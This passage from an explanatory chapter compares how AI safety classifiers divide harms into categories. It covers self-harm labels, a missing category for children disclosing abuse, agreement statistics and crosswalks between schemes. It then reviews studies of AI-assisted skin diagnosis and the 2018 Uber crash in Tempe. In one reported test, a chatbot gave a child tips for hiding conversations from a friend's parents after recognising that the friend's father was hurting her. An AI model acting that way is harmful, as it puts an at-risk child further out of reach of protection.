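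|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 13 | Three categories: self-harm in general, a stated intention, and instructions |
| Llama Guard 3 and 4 | 14 | One category, for responses that enable, encourage or endorse it |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 4 | One category, for any language about it |
| ShieldGemma | 4 | Part of "Dangerous Content", together with harm to others |
| Perspective API | 6 | None |

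Suppose a user writes that they are about to harm themselves. OpenAI's scheme puts this message in a different category from instructions for self-harm, so a platform could offer the user a crisis line and delete the instructions. Azure's label would be correct but too coarse to separate the two. The label from ShieldGemma, a Google model, could also mean that someone wants help attacking another person. Llama Guard's definition, read literally, doesn't cover the message, because it concerns responses that encourage self-harm and not a person's own plans. Perspective API, a comment-rating service from Google's Jigsaw unit, has categories for insults, profanity and threats, but none for self-harm.

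The number of categories in a scheme is a poor guide to its level of detail because that number also depends on how many subjects the scheme covers. Llama Guard has one more category than OpenAI's model but is less detailed on self-harm. It also has categories for defamation, intellectual property and elections, which OpenAI's scheme lacks.

Category names are unreliable too. Llama Guard's "hate" category covers text that demeans people for their personal characteristics. Egal and Taskin list the "hate speech" category in Google's Gemini filters as covering rude, disrespectful or profane content, and the "harassment" category as including comments about someone's identity. Matching these two schemes by name would pair the wrong categories.

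### A category that no scheme has

Egal and Taskin wanted to know whether any scheme has a category for a child who mentions, without asking for help, that someone is hurting them. They call this passive disclosure of external harm. For each of the 174 categories, they recorded whether the definition describes the system's output, the user's intent or the user's situation. If it describes the user's situation, they also recorded who or what causes the harm.

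| What the definition describes | Categories |
|---|---|
| The system's output | 104 |
| The user's intent | 25 |
| The user's situation, or an effect on the user | 15 |
| Too little information to tell | 30 |

In ten of the 15 categories about the user's situation, the AI system causes the harm, for example by making a child emotionally dependent on it. One category, from OpenAI, covers people who intend to harm themselves, two cover the user's personal information, and two don't specify a cause. None covers harm that another person is doing to the user. Many schemes mention child abuse, but only as something that a system must not produce or a user must not request.

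This finding covers the 144 categories with usable definitions. For most of the other 30, the developers had published only a name, such as "Mental Health & Over-Reliance Crisis" in WildGuard, an open guard model. Some of the 144 definitions can be read another way. For example, Azure's violence category covers "language related to physical actions intended to hurt" someone, which fits a child's statement that a parent hits them.

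If Azure's classifier did flag that statement, its category would be too coarse, because the same label would cover the child's report and a violent threat. But the label would be true, a reviewer working through the posts about violence would find the report, and the developer could solve the problem by splitting the category. When the category is missing, the child's message never reaches a reviewer, because many guards score each category separately and label a text safe if no score is high enough. Splitting the existing categories wouldn't change that, and the records wouldn't show how many such messages the guard had missed. The skin classifier would make a more visible mistake with an eighth disease, because its seven probabilities must add up to 1, so it would always rank one of its seven diseases highest.

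If a scheme has no specific category for some unsafe content, an "other" category can still let the classifier flag it, though without identifying the type of harm. NVIDIA's Aegis scheme has such a category, but it helps only if the classifier detects that the content is unsafe. *ProGuard* (2025) tests whether models can detect that a risk fits no existing category and propose a name for it.

Egal and Taskin also tried five invented conversations on six consumer chatbots in August 2026. In one, a child doing homework apologises for a delay and says they were outside until one because their mother's boyfriend "was in a mood again". Five chatbots expressed sympathy and returned to the homework, and the sixth mentioned only the homework. In another, a child says a friend's father pulls her hair and asks how to keep their conversations secret from the friend's parents. All six chatbots recognised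 the harm and suggested getting help, but one then gave tips for hiding the messages. None of the 30 responses included the kind of open question that specialists in interviewing children recommend.

The researchers attribute this to the missing category, but the experiment can't establish the cause. It tested chatbots, not the classifiers from the audit, and didn't compare them with a chatbot whose developers used such a category.

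A new category would also need an action to go with it. These schemes use flags to block, filter or refuse, but suppressing a child's message could be worse than missing it. Telling a parent is dangerous if the parent is causing the harm. Children also often say things like "my dad yelled at me", so a sensitive classifier would flag many ordinary complaints. Developers can't tell which messages the category should contain until someone has decided what should happen after a disclosure.

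### Agreement depends on the level

Suppose two guard models read the same 100 posts. Both flag 30, both clear 60, and they disagree about the other 10. They name the same category for only 12 of the 30 posts that both flag.

| Result | Posts | Same verdict on safety | Same specific verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both clear the post | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only one flags it | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Both flag it, same category | 12 | 12 | 12 |
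| Both flag it, different categories | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 72 |

The models agree on 90 posts if the only question is whether to hide a post, and on 72 if the category must match too. The 72 overstates their agreement on posts that need action, because it includes 60 that nobody has to handle. If one team deals with self-harm and another with threats, the choice of model determines which team receives 18 of the 30 posts that both models flag.

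The drop is larger after correcting for chance. If each model flags 35 posts, they would agree by chance on whether a post is safe 54.5% of the time, so kappa for that judgment is 0.78. If they also spread their flags evenly over the same four categories, kappa for the specific verdicts is 0.49.

Merging categories never lowers the percentage of agreement, because two labels that already match will still match afterward. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) gives an example using grades of harmfulness. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet regraded 9,450 chatbot responses, it agreed with the study's main judge on 94.0% of the safe-or-unsafe verdicts but only 86.8% of the exact grades.

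Where developers divide a scale also affects how often models agree. *MUSE* (2026) compares WildGuard, which labels a response harmful or not harmful, with a GPT-5.2 judge that also has a label for partly complying with a harmful request. On 290 responses from longer conversations, the two agreed 62.1% of the time when only full compliance counted as harmful. Counting partial compliance as harmful too raised agreement to 77.9%, a gain of about 46 responses, without changing either system's answers.

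In the same study, agreement on 1,175 single requests was 98.3%, but kappa was only 0.65. Nearly all those responses must have been harmless, and two systems that label almost everything harmless will agree most of the time even if they flag different cases as harmful.

Similar totals are not good evidence of agreement either. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), Llama Guard flagged an average of 14% of answers, ShieldGemma 17% and WildGuard 20%, but kappa was 0.66 between Llama Guard and WildGuard and below 0.5 between ShieldGemma and each of the others. At these flagging rates, a kappa of 0.47 means that two systems disagree on roughly 15% of all answers, about as many as either of them flags.

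### Crosswalks and the information they lose

Comparing specific categories from two schemes requires a crosswalk, a table that translates one scheme's categories into the other's. A crosswalk from OpenAI's three self-harm categories to Azure's one is easy to write because all three map to the same label. In the opposite direction, Azure's label could correspond to any of OpenAI's three, and determining which requires someone to reread the text.

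*Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) maps the categories of 13 guardrails onto six of its own. It uses those six to classify 1,341 texts in Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore, and their translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. The paper matches categories by definition, so "harassment" becomes "insults", and leaves out those with no counterpart, such as intellectual property. It acknowledges that the mapping is imprecise. *LionGuard 2* (2025), which uses the same six categories, maps Azure's "hate" to either insults or one of two levels of hateful content, so a count of Azure's "hate" flags can't show how many texts were merely insulting.

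Some crosswalks also translate the scores. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) converts Azure's scale from 0 to 7, Google Model Armor's from 0 to 3 and Lakera Guard's five verbal levels into numbers between 0 and 1. Lakera's "likely" becomes 0.50 and Azure's 4 becomes 0.572. But Azure's scale measures how severe the content is, while Lakera's measures confidence that there is a problem, so similar converted scores may not be comparable.

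In a many-to-many mapping, categories on both sides have several counterparts. The two skin trees are an example, because they cut across each other. Suppose a clinic has 100 lesions in the proportions of the running example and translates each malignancy label into its most common cell group:

- "malignant" becomes "keratinocytic", which is right for 35 of 60 lesions
- "benign" becomes "melanocytic", which is right for 30 of 40 lesions

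In total, 35 of the 100 translations are wrong, including those for all 25 melanomas. A common check, translating the labels back and comparing them with the originals, finds none of these errors. Every label matches here because most keratinocytic lesions are malignant and most melanocytic ones are benign.

*Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (Hosseini Moghaddam, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) maps 119 labels from 18 collections of abusive text to a new taxonomy, and uses two measures to show where the mapping merges or splits categories. A label is laconic if it maps to at most one class of the taxonomy, and a class is lucid if it receives at most one label from each collection.

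Laconicity = laconic labels / all labels

Lucidity = lucid classes / all classes

Low laconicity means the new scheme divides things more finely than the old labels, or in different places. Low lucidity means it merges labels that used to be separate. The following values come from applying the formulas to this chapter's crosswalks.

| From | To | Laconicity | Lucidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's three self-harm categories | Azure's one | 1 | 0 |
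| Azure's one self-harm category | OpenAI's three | 0 | 1 |
| Malignant and benign | The three cell groups | 0 | 0.33 |
| Twelve standard hazards | Seven merged categories | 1 | 0.43 |

The last row describes the scheme that da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) used in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*. They wanted a safety classifier small enough to run on an ordinary processor, and started from the 12 hazards that MLCommons, an industry consortium, defines. They merged hazards that had too few training examples or that a classifier could detect from similar features. They call the result "lossy but consistent" because each merged category always expands to the same list of hazards.

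One of the merged categories contains adult erotica, sexual crimes and the sexual exploitation of children. A platform may have to report child exploitation to the authorities but only put an age limit on erotica. The researchers give child abuse material the maximum severity, which restores some of the lost distinction, but a reviewer can't tell from the category alone which of the three types the content is.

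Hosseini Moghaddam and colleagues report a laconicity of 1 and a lucidity of 0.85 for their own taxonomy. Lucidity is lower because they deliberately merged some labels. For example, they dropped separate classes for individual nationalities, which go in and out of the news, and merged "Black" with "African" because ordinary readers may use the two interchangeably. The high scores are unsurprising because the researchers tested the taxonomy on the same labels they built it from, and had already split labels that combined several ideas.

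The two measures also treat all categories alike. Merging two words for the same group lowers lucidity as much as merging erotica with child abuse. A label with no matching class also counts as laconic, because the definition requires at most one match. The researchers therefore also report completeness, the share of labels that map to at least one class, which was 0.99.

No formula can detect when the mapper has misunderstood a label. In one of the 18 collections, "hate speech" means text that threatens or incites violence, while insults and humiliation are "offensive language". Other collections use "hate speech" for all of it. Pooling the collections under that name would give a classifier contradictory training examples.

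### Several guards on the same content

When different guards judge the same text, differences in their results come from the guards rather than the material. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) tested Arabic language models on 8,270 harmful prompts, each in Modern Standard Arabic and five regional varieties. Three guards then judged the same 49,620 responses from each model. One of them, Qwen3Guard, has a third label, "controversial", for responses whose harmfulness depends on the context. The table shows the share of responses counted as unsafe.

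| Guard | Fanar 2 | Karnak 1 | ALLaM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, "controversial" counted as unsafe | 9.2% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3Guard, "controversial" counted as safe | 4.2% | 9.1% | 1.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 2.7% | 8.8% | 1.5% |
| PolyGuard | 1.7% | 0.8% | 2.0% |

Counting Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", as unsafe instead of safe more than doubles the unsafe rate for Karnak 1. When it counts as safe, Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard give almost the same figures for Karnak and ALLaM, so much of their apparent disagreement comes from how the labels are mapped. PolyGuard's results make Karnak look like the safest of the three models, but relabelling would not fix this disagreement because PolyGuard found only 6.7% of the responses that human annotators had judged unsafe.

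*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems on hate speech about 125 groups of people and found systematic differences in what they classified as hateful. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, where both researchers work, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated a slur as harmful even in a sentence that praised the group, while other systems gave more weight to the overall sentiment. Both policies are defensible, but a platform that changed its supplier would also change its rules, perhaps without knowing it.

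*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) is the largest of these comparisons, covering 33 systems from 17 developers. The best systems detected 93–96% of the harmful content. The test excluded borderline requests, so these figures are weak evidence of how the systems perform when different definitions would lead to different verdicts.

Most studies that compare guards with different category schemes use only the verdicts "safe" and "unsafe". *UniGuard* (2026) converts every guard's labels to these two verdicts, and Chua and colleagues mainly report the same kind of score because many guards don't give results by category. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues decided they couldn't score their system against guards with other schemes at all. There is therefore much more evidence about whether guards agree that a text is harmful than about whether they agree on the kind of harm. Even the broad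 verdict depends on the scheme, since a guard with no category for election falsehoods may correctly label such a falsehood safe under its own rules.

### When one model's levels disagree

A single model's answers can conflict if it classifies at two levels, but some systems are designed to prevent this. *Digital Guardians* (2025) explains that OpenAI's moderation service marks each category true or false, and sets its overall flag to true if any category is true. The overall flag therefore can't conflict with the categories.

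An overall verdict can be wrong even if every score behind it is reasonable. Suppose the skin classifier flagged each diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.50 and called the lesion malignant if it had flagged any malignant diagnosis. In the running example, no single malignant diagnosis has a probability above 0.25, so the system would report no malignancy, although the total probability of malignancy is 0.60. A guard model with this kind of rule could likewise clear a post that is almost certainly harmful because none of its scores for harassment, hate or threats is high enough. Adding up those scores could overstate the probability of harm, since one post can belong to several categories, so the developer would need a separate score for harm of any kind.

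Contradictions can also arise between a category and its subcategory. OpenAI defines "hate/threatening" as hateful content that also involves violence or serious harm, so everything in it should also count as "hate". If a system scores the two separately, content can pass the cut-off for "hate/threatening" but not for "hate", unless the developer adds a rule to prevent it.

With language models, a developer can ask about each level in a separate prompt, and the answers may not match. Few direct tests of this appear to exist. A simple test would be to ask the same model whether each post is harmful in one conversation and which category it belongs to in another, with "none" as an option. If the model called a post safe in one conversation and a threat in the other, one of the answers would have to be wrong, and nobody would need to label the posts by hand to find the mistake. Matching answers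 wouldn't show that the model was right, since it could be consistently wrong at both levels.

### A shared standard or a scheme of one's own

If every developer used the same categories, most of the crosswalks would be unnecessary. The MLCommons standard, AILuminate v1.0, has 12 hazard categories, including violent crimes, privacy, defamation, and suicide and self-harm. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues argue that a public standard makes verdicts comparable and gives others something to cite, which a private scheme doesn't. It also lets researchers pool data, as Abdelnasser and colleagues did when they built their benchmark by translating several older collections into the MLCommons categories.

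A standard also has limits. The researchers had to put ten of the 14 categories in one collection, X-Safety, into "Others" because X-Safety mixes kinds of harm with methods of attack, such as asking the model to play a role. They also dropped the MLCommons category for specialised advice. Under the standard, such advice may be acceptable if it tells the user to consult a professional, and the researchers didn't trust current guards to judge that reliably. A project that adopts the standard may therefore still end up with its own version of it.

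Developers who adopt a shared standard unchanged also adopt its omissions. The MLCommons hazards describe unacceptable responses, so they include no category for a child's disclosure. They also have none for leaks of confidential company information, so da Cruz Filho and colleagues had to add one. Waibl and colleagues rejected the existing schemes they reviewed and wrote 11 categories of their own. Some of those schemes had more than 50 categories, some left out important harms, and some had several entries for cyberattacks but only one covering assault, drug offences and harassment together.

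A single supplier's scheme can also change between versions. *Opir* (2026) reports that Llama Guard started with six categories, while Egal and Taskin count 14 in versions 3 and 4. Aegis went from 13 categories to 12 core ones and nine finer ones. A platform that updated its guard model could see reports of some harm rise or fall only because the category boundaries had changed.

The case for custom categories is that the organisation deploying a guard knows what it will do with each verdict. A homework helper for children and a forum for crime novelists have good reason to treat the same description of violence differently. This took a lot of work with older classifiers. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that models with a fixed set of categories need new training or labels before they can handle a different set, and proposes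 a model that can follow categories it was not trained on.

Llama Guard takes its list of categories from the prompt, so a developer can use a different list, as da Cruz Filho and colleagues note. But its makers trained it on a fixed set, and it may apply unfamiliar categories less reliably.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) uses a much more detailed scheme, dividing 46 policies into 2,940 subcategories. It uses the subcategories mainly to generate training examples, pairing each harmful kind of request with a harmless one on the same topic. Moderators don't have to choose among all these labels, so the scheme can be very fine for training and much coarser for the people who act on the classifications.

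An organisation can keep its own distinctions and still compare its results with others' if each local category fits inside a single standard one. For example, it could divide the MLCommons category for suicide and self-harm into stated intentions, instructions and everything else. Its staff would use these three categories, and its public reports would merge them back into the full MLCommons category. The reports would list categories with no standard counterpart, such as a child's disclosure, separately.

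Subdividing a standard's categories becomes difficult when a local distinction applies to many of them. A platform that handles everything involving minors differently would have to split each of the standard's 12 hazards in two, and some of the resulting 24 categories would have very few examples. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues merged categories partly because of such shortages. Subdividing is therefore more practical with a language model that can follow a written definition than with a classifier that has to learn each category from labelled examples.

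## What labels at the wrong level do to decisions

An organisation that has settled on its categories still has to find out what people do with them. Few experiments change the level of detail in an AI system's output and then measure the effect on its readers. The closest test uses the seven diagnoses of the running example. Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, recruited 302 people from 41 countries, including 169 certified dermatologists, 77 dermatologists in training and 38 general practitioners. Participants looked at images of skin lesions and chose one of the seven diagnoses. They then chose again with one of four kinds of help:

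- seven probabilities from a neural network, one for each diagnosis
- a single probability of malignancy from the same network
- similar images with known diagnoses, which the network had picked from a database
- the share of votes that each diagnosis had received from 511 earlier human raters

The network's probabilities for the seven diagnoses raised average accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. The malignancy probability and the similar images did not improve accuracy. The earlier raters' votes did, although no AI produced them. Both kinds of help that worked gave a figure for each diagnosis, so the form of the help seems to have mattered as well as its source.

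### One number for a seven-way question

These scores count only whether participants named the right diagnosis, so the malignancy probability's failure to help is no surprise. A single number is too coarse to show whether a cancer is a melanoma or a basal cell carcinoma. Suppose a doctor mistakes a basal cell carcinoma for a mole and then sees "84% malignant". The doctor now has good reason to give up "mole" but still has to choose among three malignant diagnoses. If the doctor had said "melanoma" instead, the number would seem to confirm the mistake.

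The malignancy probability could still be a good guide to whether to take a biopsy, since it was all the doctor needed in the earlier calculation. Tschandl and colleagues suggest that it may be useful for simple two-way decisions like this, but nobody in this part of the experiment had to make one. A fair test would show some doctors only the malignancy probability and others the seven probabilities, ask both groups whether to take a biopsy, and weigh each mistake by the harm it does.

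The seven numbers don't seem to have overloaded anyone. Participants took an average of 4.6 seconds with them, 5.2 seconds with the malignancy probability, 5.6 seconds with no help and 16.5 seconds with the similar images. They looked at fewer of the similar images as the test went on.

When people changed their diagnosis after seeing the seven probabilities, they nearly always switched to the one the network ranked first. If they kept a different diagnosis, the network had usually ranked it second or third. They were also more likely to switch when the network gave its top-ranked diagnosis a much higher probability than theirs.

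This habit suits a test that asks people to choose among seven diagnoses, but it could mislead a doctor deciding on a biopsy. For the lesion in the running example, a doctor whose first guess was dermatofibroma (0.03) would probably switch to nevus (0.30), the most probable diagnosis. The display also shows the probabilities of the three malignant diagnoses, but nothing in the experiment suggests that people add them up.

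The gain also varied widely around the average. Experts gained 13.4 percentage points when they were unsure of their first diagnosis and had no measurable gain when they were confident. Among the seven diagnoses, the gain was largest for actinic keratosis and intraepithelial carcinoma, at 31.5 points. A clinic that sees few of these lesions should expect less benefit.

### From the diagnosis to the treatment decision

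In another part of the study, dermatologists reconsidered what to do about suspicious lesions that they had earlier handled in person, this time with the seven probabilities. The researchers didn't tell them that the patients were their own. In 7 of 45 decisions about benign lesions, the dermatologists switched from removing the lesion to monitoring it. The number of malignant lesions they chose to monitor instead of remove did not increase.

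This result is encouraging but fragile, because with the losses from the biopsy example, one more missed cancer would have outweighed all seven avoided operations. The dermatologists also saw only the seven probabilities, so we can't tell from this result whether a malignancy probability would have done as well or better.

The same paper gives a good example of wrong diagnoses that still lead to the right action. Tschandl and colleagues ran their network on photographs that 93 patients had taken of 596 suspicious lesions. Some showed kinds of lesion that were absent from the training images, and others were of poor quality. The network's diagnosis was right for only 53.9% of the images, compared with 76.2% for images of the usual kind. Yet it identified 95.2% of the patients with skin cancer and correctly cleared 59.2% of those without it. Confusing one cancer with another does no harm when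 the decision is who should see a doctor. The sample contained no melanomas and few cancers of any kind, so it provides little evidence about melanoma, the most dangerous case.

A later study also found that AI help improves diagnosis, but it didn't repeat the comparison between levels. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested a newer model with 41 readers and the same seven diagnoses. The model improved their accuracy by 11%. In a separate test with 128 skin conditions, it improved the diagnoses of health workers who weren't dermatologists by 16.5%. Readers without specialist training can therefore benefit from very fine categories, at least when their task is to name the condition. The study isn't fully independent, since Tschandl and Kittler took part in it.

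Some evidence suggests that AI can also help clinicians choose among many diagnoses. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (2024) describes a study by Han and colleagues that covered both this task and the choice between benign and malignant. With the algorithm's help, clinicians found more of the true cases and raised fewer false alarms on both tasks. The improvement was statistically significant for the less experienced clinicians.

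*Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis (PROVE-AI study)* (2023) has a design closer to clinical practice. Dermatologists estimated the chance of melanoma in their own patients before seeing an algorithm's score, so the researchers could examine how the score affected their estimates and choice of management. This design compares one score with no score. To find which level of detail is better for a biopsy decision, researchers would also need a group of dermatologists who saw separate probabilities for several diagnoses.

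### When the detailed output is wrong

Tschandl and colleagues also tested the effect of misleading output. For images that the network had diagnosed correctly, they rearranged the seven probabilities so that a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis had the highest probability. Among 155 participants, the median change in accuracy was +9.5% with the real output and −6.3% with the altered output. Participants at every level of experience, including experts, did worse with the altered output than they had alone.

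Wrong labels can do damage at any level of detail, but how much depends on the decision. For a malignant lesion, two of the six wrong diagnoses are also malignant, and for a benign lesion, three of the six are also benign. If the researchers chose each wrong diagnosis equally often, the top diagnosis in between a third and a half of the altered outputs is still correct about malignancy. A doctor who followed one of these would get the diagnosis wrong but could still make the right decision about a biopsy. The reported loss of accuracy doesn't separate these harmless mistakes from dangerous ones, such as mistaking a melanoma for a mole.

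A faulty malignancy probability would not produce harmless mistakes of this kind. If it favored the wrong category, every doctor who followed it would make the wrong choice about the biopsy. But a network has to make a larger error to get the broad category wrong. The experiment introduced errors deliberately, so it can't show which effect is stronger in practice.

### Longer lists at the same level

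Several other experiments change what people see alongside an AI system's answer without changing the level of the categories. They show how people handle additional detail, but they can't show which level is best.

Studies of the lists that conformal methods produce mostly vary how many answers a person sees. Hullman and colleagues describe two earlier studies of how people use such lists. In Zhang and colleagues' 2024 image-labelling task, some participants chose an answer first and then checked whether it was on the list, while others considered only the labels on the list. Lu and colleagues interviewed clinicians in 2022 and found that they would use a list to rule out conditions that made a treatment risky, or to identify patients who should stay in hospital. For both purposes, whether a list contains any dangerous condition matters more than how many conditions it contains.

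The best length for a list also depends on the reader's skill. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates an expert, who always recognises the right answer if it is on the list, and a guesser, who picks from the list at random. Suppose the system lists four diagnoses for the lesion in the running example: nevus and the three malignant ones. The list contains the right diagnosis with probability 0.90, so the expert is right 90% of the time and the guesser 22.5%. If the system listed only "nevus", both would be right 30% of the time, which is worse for the expert but better for the guesser. Real readers presumably fall somewhere between the two.

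The entries' level of detail could also affect decisions. Hullman and colleagues consider a reader who treats everything on a list as equally likely. Given the same four diagnoses, three of them malignant, this reader would put the chance of cancer at 75%. If the system merged those three and listed "malignant or nevus", the reader would put it at 50%. The correct figure, given that the truth is on the list, is 67%. All three figures justify a biopsy, but if a treatment were worth giving only above 60%, the reader would choose it after seeing the four diagnoses and reject it after seeing the merged list. The earlier preference study of hierarchical lists varied the grouping but didn't test decisions.

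### The top answer, with and without the rest

The skin experiment had no group that saw only the network's first choice, so it can't show how much the other six probabilities contributed. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They had 100 people work out which panel was missing from a visual pattern, and 80 people answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Each group had 20 people, and the AI answered six of every ten problems correctly.

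On the puzzles, people working alone were right 24.6% of the time, while the groups that saw the AI's answer averaged between 53.5% and 60.5%. The group that also saw a probability for every possible answer had the highest average, but the differences among the groups with AI help could easily be due to chance. On the LSAT questions, people were right 48.5% of the time with the AI's answer alone and 47.0% with the probabilities as well. A written explanation from a language model raised accuracy to 72.5%.

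This, together with the habit of switching to the network's first choice, suggests that the top diagnosis may account for much of the improvement in the skin experiment. The comparison is limited, though, because a modest benefit from the probabilities would be hard to detect with 20 people in a group. Puzzle answers also don't form useful categories as skin diagnoses do, so there is nothing to gain by adding up their probabilities.

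### Reasons shown with a two-way label

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of detail, the features behind a label. A concept bottleneck model first detects features that people can understand, then uses them to choose a label. In one experiment, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and the model's features included time pressure and a request to reply. In the other, 342 people sorted photographs of birds into two species of sparrow, with features such as a striped chest. Each person judged ten items. Some had the model's help, and its label was right for eight of the ten.

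| Help | Emails: correct answers | Sparrows: correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and features | 83% | 82% |
| Label and features that users could correct | 83% | 83% |

The categories were the same in every group, so this experiment varied the explanation and not the level of detail. The features aren't subtypes of the label either, since a feature such as time pressure can occur in an honest email as well as a fraudulent one.

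The features added little to average accuracy, and the differences from the label alone weren't statistically significant in either experiment. For emails, the features helped mainly when the model was wrong. In those cases, people who saw them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. A reader who sees that the model has missed an obvious feature has a reason to distrust its answer that the label alone doesn't give.

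Correcting the features helped with the sparrows, but about a third of the people who could do so never tried. Those who did try were right 86% of the time overall, significantly better than with the label alone. They may have been more careful, although Bogani and colleagues point out that the same selection made no difference for emails. The researchers suggest that such detail helps most when people find the task hard and the features are easy to check.

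### Finer displays of doubt

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) uses "granularity" to mean the level at which a system shows its uncertainty. The researchers asked 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from a language model. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or a score for each word.

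| Uncertainty display | Agreed with the AI | Followed a link to check | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.674 | 0.557 | 0.657 |
| Whole answer | 0.657 | No significant change | 0.617 |
| Each step | 0.669 | 0.318 | 0.646 |
| Each word | 0.730 | No significant change | 0.648 |

People who saw a score for every word agreed with the AI more often than those who saw none. The difference was less than half an answer per person over the eight questions and was barely statistically significant. The effect on checking was larger, as people who saw a score for each step were much less likely to follow links and did fewer web searches. One of them explained that the AI tool had seemed to summarise all the key information.

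The extra detail therefore seems to have led the readers to do less of their own checking without making their answers more accurate. This resembles the theoretical example of the doctor who stopped investigating after receiving partial advice, except that the extra detail here was about the system's confidence, and the medical answer stayed the same.

The displays also differed in more than their level of detail. The whole-answer score was a bar, the scores for steps formed a diagram of linked arguments, and the scores for words were shades of red. The word scores came from the probabilities the model used to produce its text, while the others came from asking the model how sure it was. Villavicencio and colleagues defend these differences, arguing that each level needs its own method and picture in real systems. But the differences mean that the diagram, rather than the finer detail, may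 have discouraged people from checking.

### The Tempe crash

In all these experiments, a person reads the output and can question it. When software acts on a label, a distinction that doesn't matter for the decision can cause harm that no reader has a chance to prevent. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software, with a human operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the impact in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

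The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. It then predicted the object's path from the usual goal of that type of object and the object's earlier positions. For instance, it normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and treated it as stationary.

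Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions and treated the object as new. The table shows how this affected its predictions for the woman. The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour (mph) when it detected her.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
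| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane, directly in its path |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds there was no longer room. The car could now avoid her only by braking harder than the software allowed. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in such an emergency, so that it could check for a false alarm or the operator could take over. When that second ended, the car could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits, and the design didn't allow hard braking just to reduce the force of an impact. At 0.2 seconds the software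 sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

The decision to slow down depended only on whether something was moving into the car's path. The labels "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" didn't show this, because an object of any type may be moving into the path or staying out of it. Once the movement is known, the labels are also finer than the decision requires, since the car should avoid all three. Uncertainty about the type affected the braking only because the software discarded the information about movement each time it reclassified the object.

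The woman's positions would have been enough to predict the danger. According to the NTSB, she was about 10 feet from the edge of the central reservation 5.6 seconds before impact and had just entered the left lane at 3.9 seconds. Based on the widths of the road and its lanes, the left lane began about 20 feet from the central reservation, so she was moving at nearly 6 feet per second. At that speed she would cross the 13.6-foot lane and reach the car's lane about 1.5 seconds before impact, which is when the software recorded her there. Extending her movement in a straight line could have predicted this more than two seconds earlier.

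There was also time to use such a prediction. At 2.6 seconds, when the label first changed to "bicycle", the car was about 160 feet from the point of impact. A rough calculation from its speed and the software's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake gives a stopping distance of about 140 feet. The car could have stopped without an emergency manoeuvre, though a delay of half a second would have used up the margin.

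Uber's "other" was a separate category alongside "vehicle" and "bicycle", not a broader one that included them, and the software assumed that objects in it wouldn't move. A true parent category, such as "moving object", would have kept the position, speed and direction that the software had already measured, just as "malignant" keeps everything that its three diagnoses have in common. Each time the label changed to "other", the software therefore replaced useful information with a false assumption.

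Better classification alone might not have solved the problem. The software never assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, although it could predict such a crossing from their movement if it kept labelling them as pedestrians. Even if it had classified the woman as a pedestrian at 2.6 seconds, the new label would have erased her earlier positions.

An object's type does help predict its path. A car in the next lane usually stays there, and software that braked for every object that moved slightly sideways would stop constantly. Uber said it introduced the one-second delay because of concern about false alarms. The risk of false alarms is a reason to use the type as additional evidence about where an object will go, but it doesn't justify deleting the record of the object's past movement.

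### The operator and the redesign

The operator couldn't correct the labels because she never saw them. Her tablet showed the route and the car's movement. A more detailed display would probably not have helped, since from about 6 seconds before impact until about 1 second before, she was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She needed only a signal to take over, and the software gave none when it began to hold off braking 1.2 seconds before impact.

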